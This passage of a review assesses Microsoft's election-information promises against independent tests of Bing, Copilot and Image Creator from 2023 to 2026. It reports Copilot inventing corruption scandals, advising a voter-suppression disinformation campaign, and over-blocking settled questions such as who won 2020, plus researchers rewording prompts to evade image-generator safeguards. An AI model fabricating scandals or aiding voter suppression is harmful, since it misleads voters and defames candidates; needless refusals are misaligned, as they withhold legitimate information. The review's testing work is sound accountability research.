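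The review covers the November commitments only where Microsoft mentioned them in support of the accord. The Center listed the Election Communications Hubs under engagement with civil society and experts, where Microsoft scored "met" based on Hutson's statement that the hubs existed. It listed MTAC under transparency, where Microsoft scored only "partial" because it had published no reports on the deceptive AI content it removed. The Center's ratings do not include Microsoft's support for the Senate bill.

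## Election information on Bing and Copilot

Microsoft's promise about Bing covered searches on "election administration", such as how to register or where to vote, but did not clearly cover questions about who is standing or whether a scandal is real. Outside researchers repeatedly tested Bing's chatbot but seem not to have tested the search page.

### What Microsoft did in search

Smith and Hutson said the new partnerships would build on existing ones with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and ClaimReview, a system for tagging fact-checks so that search engines can find them. They didn't explain what each new partner would do. The National Association of State Election Directors fits the promise best, because its members know which sites are official. EFE and Reporters Without Borders are more useful for news than for voter registration deadlines.

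Before the European elections of June 2024, Bing displayed election banners and tailored its results to the EU's 24 official languages, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the deepfake challenge ahead of the European elections* (2024). The results linked to European Parliament pages on when, where and how to vote. Those pages are reputable but may not have been detailed enough, because each EU country sets its own voting procedures. *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024), by the Berlin nonprofit Democracy Reporting International, argued that only the national election authorities' sites were completely reliable on those procedures.

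Bing gave American voters a fuller service. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Bing is "laser focused" on providing information about the US Election* (2024) described a page with candidates, polling figures, news and live results, plus a "How to vote" link that helped people register. Masterson had told senators that this kind of feature would start with the presidential primaries. Windows Central called the page new when election day was "just around the corner", so it is unclear whether Microsoft had an earlier version for the primaries.

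All of this matches the wording of the promise. But nobody seems to have published a test of Bing's ordinary results, for example by searching for the registration deadline in every state and recording which site came first.

### The chatbot's answers in 2023

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics gathered the data for their study of the Swiss and German elections between 21 August and 2 October 2023. They asked 867 questions, many of them repeatedly, and collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen people who knew the languages and local politics then classified 1,374 of these. They found that 30% were accurate, 39% were evasive and 31% contained factual errors. (One passage in the study swaps the first and last figures, but the counts are 416 accurate answers and 420 with errors.)

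The 30% is a strict measure because AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics counted an answer as evasive if it gave the information but warned that this might be incomplete or out of date. Some of the evasive answers would therefore still have helped a voter. But the errors were often basic. The chatbot was right three of the 13 times it was asked for the parties' top candidates in Hesse, and it often named a former state premier who had retired more than a year earlier. It also invented a corruption story about a Swiss member of parliament and, as WIRED reported, supported it with links to five websites, including the politician's own.

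The chatbot answered accurately 52% of the time in English, but only 28% in German and 19% in French. Its accuracy on the questions the researchers asked daily barely improved as the elections approached, even though more information was becoming available.

These answers all predate the November post, so they are a baseline rather than evidence that Microsoft broke its promise. When the researchers shared their early findings, Microsoft said it had made "significant improvements" by basing answers on the top search results. It also recommended the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but left "Balanced" as the default.

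The researchers ran a small retest in November, using the questions they had shared with Microsoft plus 14 more. Polling figures were more accurate, and the chatbot no longer recommended extremist channels on the messaging app Telegram. But it still gave wrong lists of Swiss candidates, and it invented a scandal in two of three answers about corruption allegations.

WIRED questioned the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, in December, and its answers suggested that Microsoft had fixed particular responses instead of the underlying problem. Copilot refused to suggest Telegram channels for the Swiss elections but directed a reporter to a list of election-denial channels for the American one. When asked about American polling places, it linked to an article about Vladimir Putin's re-election campaign. WIRED didn't publish an error rate, so its examples show that serious mistakes continued after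 Microsoft's promise, but not how common they were.

### Questions about the European elections

In March 2024, Democracy Reporting International ran the first systematic test after the promise, asking four chatbots ten questions in each of ten languages. Copilot refused none of the questions, and of its 100 answers, 12 were incorrect, 15 were partly correct and 73 were acceptable.

That total overstates how well Copilot did on the subject of Microsoft's promise. Half the questions were about topics such as which party to vote for, and a vague, neutral answer to these counted as acceptable. The other half were about voting procedures, and Copilot got 21 of those 50 wrong or partly wrong. For instance, it wrongly told French voters that they could vote by post.

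When Euronews asked Microsoft about the findings on its chatbot's errors, the company cited its election protection commitments, including the one to provide "authoritative election information" on Bing. This may have been a stock reply, but it leaves Microsoft little ground to object when others apply the Bing commitment to the chatbot.

Democracy Reporting International repeated the procedural questions on 22 and 24 May, two weeks before the vote, for *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*. Copilot's wrong or partly wrong answers fell from 21 in March to 11, mostly because this time it refused to answer 20 of the 50 questions, including every one in English and Portuguese. Among the 30 it answered, the error rate was 37%, compared with 42% in March.

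Some of the remaining errors could have caused people to lose their right to appeal or discouraged them from voting. Copilot gave a German user the wrong authority and deadline for challenging the European election result because it relied on an article about workplace council elections. It told Greek voters to register, although Greece registers them automatically. In the same month, the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV tested three chatbots in German, English and Russian for *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections* (2024) and found that Copilot gave confused answers about the leading candidates.

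Democracy Reporting International called the May errors "disinformation", a word that implies intent, because Microsoft already knew about the problem. That goes too far, since failing to fix a known fault can be negligent but isn't the same as wanting to deceive voters. The refusals also show that Microsoft was trying to fix the fault.

### How the blocking worked

Romano, Stanusch and colleagues examined the code of Copilot's web page for *Chatbots*, a study by AI Forensics and university researchers. They concluded that the refusals came from a separate filter, which replaced the chatbot's answer with the fixed message "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and a suggestion to search Bing. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) dated this filter to May 2024 in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*.

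Microsoft's filter let some bad answers through and blocked some harmless ones.

In June, *Google's and Microsoft's AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won* (Gilbert, 2024) reported that Copilot would not name the winner of the 2020 American election, or even of the first one. Chatbots from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic answered both questions. Microsoft's Jeff Jones said that "some election-related prompts may be redirected to search" while the company worked on its tools. Redirecting makes more sense for questions about registration deadlines, where a wrong answer can keep someone from voting. There was little to gain from withholding a result that had been settled for more than three years, especially when three in ten Americans still believed the election had been stolen.

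Romano and colleagues measured the blocking on 17 and 18 July. They wrote 50 questions about the European elections and 50 about the American one, then asked Copilot each question twice in each of ten languages. Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 European queries and 542 of the 1,000 American ones. Google's Gemini blocked 98%, although the researchers tested it by hand with only 100 questions in five languages.

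The share of election questions that Copilot blocked varied widely by language. For the European elections, it blocked 90% of questions in English, 80% in Polish and 72% in French, but only 28% in German, the EU's most common native language. For the American election, it blocked 96% in English and about half in Spanish. Small changes in wording also affected the rate. In a separate test, Copilot blocked 81% of questions that used the phrase "European parliamentary" and 62% of otherwise identical ones that used "Euro".

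The researchers did not check how many of the unblocked answers were right. Europeans had also finished voting more than a month earlier, so the July figures can't show how often Copilot blocked their questions during the campaign. But Democracy Reporting International had found similar gaps between languages in May.

### From the German state elections to the American vote

AlgorithmWatch then ran a much larger test on elections in three German states. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) reported the interim results before Thuringia and Saxony voted on 1 September. Microsoft replied that Copilot relied on highly ranked search results and that the company was monitoring the elections to improve its systems.

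AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* gave the full results. The researchers collected 598,717 answers to 817 questions from four AI models between 29 July and 30 September. In August, Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions, close to the rates Romano and colleagues had found in German a few weeks earlier. AlgorithmWatch shared its findings with Microsoft and used Brandenburg's election on 22 September to check for changes. By then, Copilot was blocking about 80%.

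The filter usually blocked questions about how the election worked, but it blocked as few as 2% of some types of questions about parties or candidates. This still left candidates exposed to invented scandals like those AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found a year earlier.

When Copilot did answer, about 5 to 10% of its answers contained clear factual errors, compared with an error rate of 31% in 2023. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the researchers had also changed the questions, and Copilot was now blocking many of the procedural ones it had often got wrong. It included links in 93% of its answers, mostly to reliable sources.

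Microsoft also gave AlgorithmWatch some usage data, which is rare in this field. In the four days around each vote, Copilot received a few thousand queries that were probably about the election. If it received 3,000 for Brandenburg and responded as it did in the tests, it would have blocked 2,400 and given 30 to 60 clearly wrong answers. Real users may have asked more about candidates, which would raise the number of wrong answers, but probably few people were misled in any one state election.

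About three months after the July test, Stanusch and colleagues again asked Copilot 50 questions about the European elections in four languages. The share it blocked had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Blocking rates were now more equal across languages, but only because they had dropped where the filter had worked best. Microsoft may have relaxed the filter because the European elections were over. The researchers did not repeat the American questions, so the retest doesn't show how strict the filter was just before the presidential vote.

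On 13 September, San Diego State University recorded Copilot correctly answering that the 2020 election had not been stolen. In June, it had refused to discuss a closely related subject. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* tested five AI products on 4 and 5 November with five false rumours about the American election. Copilot debunked four and declined to discuss the other. ChatGPT did not clearly debunk any, although Copilot also used OpenAI's models.

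This was Copilot's best result in any of the tests, but it came from a sample of five. Proof News also took the rumours from a list kept by NewsGuard, Microsoft's existing partner, and fact-checkers had already debunked them. Copilot could therefore find the answers in its search results, which is easier than working out the rules for voting from abroad.

Tests of Copilot became scarce after 2024. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok for biased voting advice, but not Copilot, according to Particle News' *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots after tests show skew*. Microsoft's AI repeated the fake video about a Texas Senate candidate in 2026, which shows that errors still occurred but not how often. No published test seems to measure Copilot's accuracy on the 2026 midterms.

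### Whether a refusal keeps the promise

Democracy Reporting International argued that voters are better off with no answer than with a partly wrong one. This is convincing for questions about procedure, because voters know to look elsewhere when they get a refusal but have no reason to check a wrong deadline that is stated confidently.

A refusal that sends people to Bing is also consistent with the November wording, which covers search results. It is harder to reconcile with Shaw's later assurance about giving *Copilot users* authoritative election information, because a message saying that Copilot can't respond contains none. Nobody tested what people found on Bing, so it is unclear whether the referral helped them.

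Microsoft could have done better by following Democracy Reporting International's April 2024 recommendation that chatbots answer procedural questions only with links to the election authorities. Copilot would then have done what Microsoft had promised for search. Instead, Copilot displayed a message that summer directing users to Bing in general. In the refusal that Proof News recorded in November, Copilot suggested that local election authorities could help but did not name one.

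For much of 2024, Copilot answered most election questions from German speakers, so they were less likely than English speakers to get a refusal and more likely to get a wrong answer.

### Microsoft's image generator

Microsoft's Image Creator could also produce deceptive images about elections, despite a policy against them. In a test published in March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators. If a plain request failed, the researchers reworded it to get around the safeguards, so the results show what a determined user could do. Image Creator produced a realistic, misleading picture for 38% of the prompts, close to the average of 41%. It blocked every attempt to show Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation. But it produced misleading images for 75% of the prompts about voting, the worst result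 of the four, including pictures of ballots in a dumpster and of election workers damaging voting machines. Microsoft had protected candidates' likenesses, the main concern of its November post, much better than trust in the vote.

### What made Microsoft change Copilot

The European Commission was asking about both Bing and Copilot. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines, including Bing, to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. Bing's first transparency report under the Act came out the day before Microsoft's November 2023 post. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found that the report mentioned the chatbot once and did not explain how Microsoft would limit the risk to elections.

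On 14 March 2024 the European Commission sent questions about generative AI to Bing and seven other services, with answers on elections due by 5 April, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024). Bing's reply left out internal documents and data that the Commission wanted, so the Commission announced a legally binding request on 17 May in *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). It said it suspected Bing had breached the Digital Services Act, named Copilot and Image Creator, and gave Microsoft until 27 May to reply or risk a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. Microsoft's answers are not public, and Stanusch and colleagues found no announcement of a formal investigation.

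Researchers were pressing Microsoft in the same weeks. AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur had asked Copilot for a strategy to discourage Dutch people from voting in the European elections. Copilot suggested spreading "deliberately incorrect information" through anonymous channels, with slogans such as "the EU wants to ban our cheese". Nieuwsuur informed Microsoft. Romano and colleagues then repeated the questions from 22 to 24 April, and Copilot no longer suggested disinformation. The general block on election questions followed in May.

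Romano and colleagues credited both the researchers and the Commission for the block. The dates support this, but they can't distinguish the researchers' influence from the Commission's. The April change came after the Commission's first request but before its binding request of 17 May, and the filter may have been added before or after that date. AI Forensics also has an interest in showing that its work gets results.

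The evidence that researchers prompted Microsoft to act is stronger for September. Copilot's blocking of German questions more than doubled within weeks of AlgorithmWatch reporting the problem, while the other companies that received findings made no visible change. Without a comparison group, AlgorithmWatch can't rule out that Microsoft was already planning the change, but AlgorithmWatch's findings are the most likely cause.

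The November promise by itself explains the improvements less well than outside complaints do, since each documented improvement followed a complaint. Four months after the promise, Microsoft's chatbot still answered every one of Democracy Reporting International's questions and got many of the procedural ones wrong. The promise may have helped critics by giving them a public standard to quote, and Jones described the blocking as part of preparing for the 2024 elections. Stanusch and colleagues discovered the later drop in blocking only by chance, when they repeated their test.
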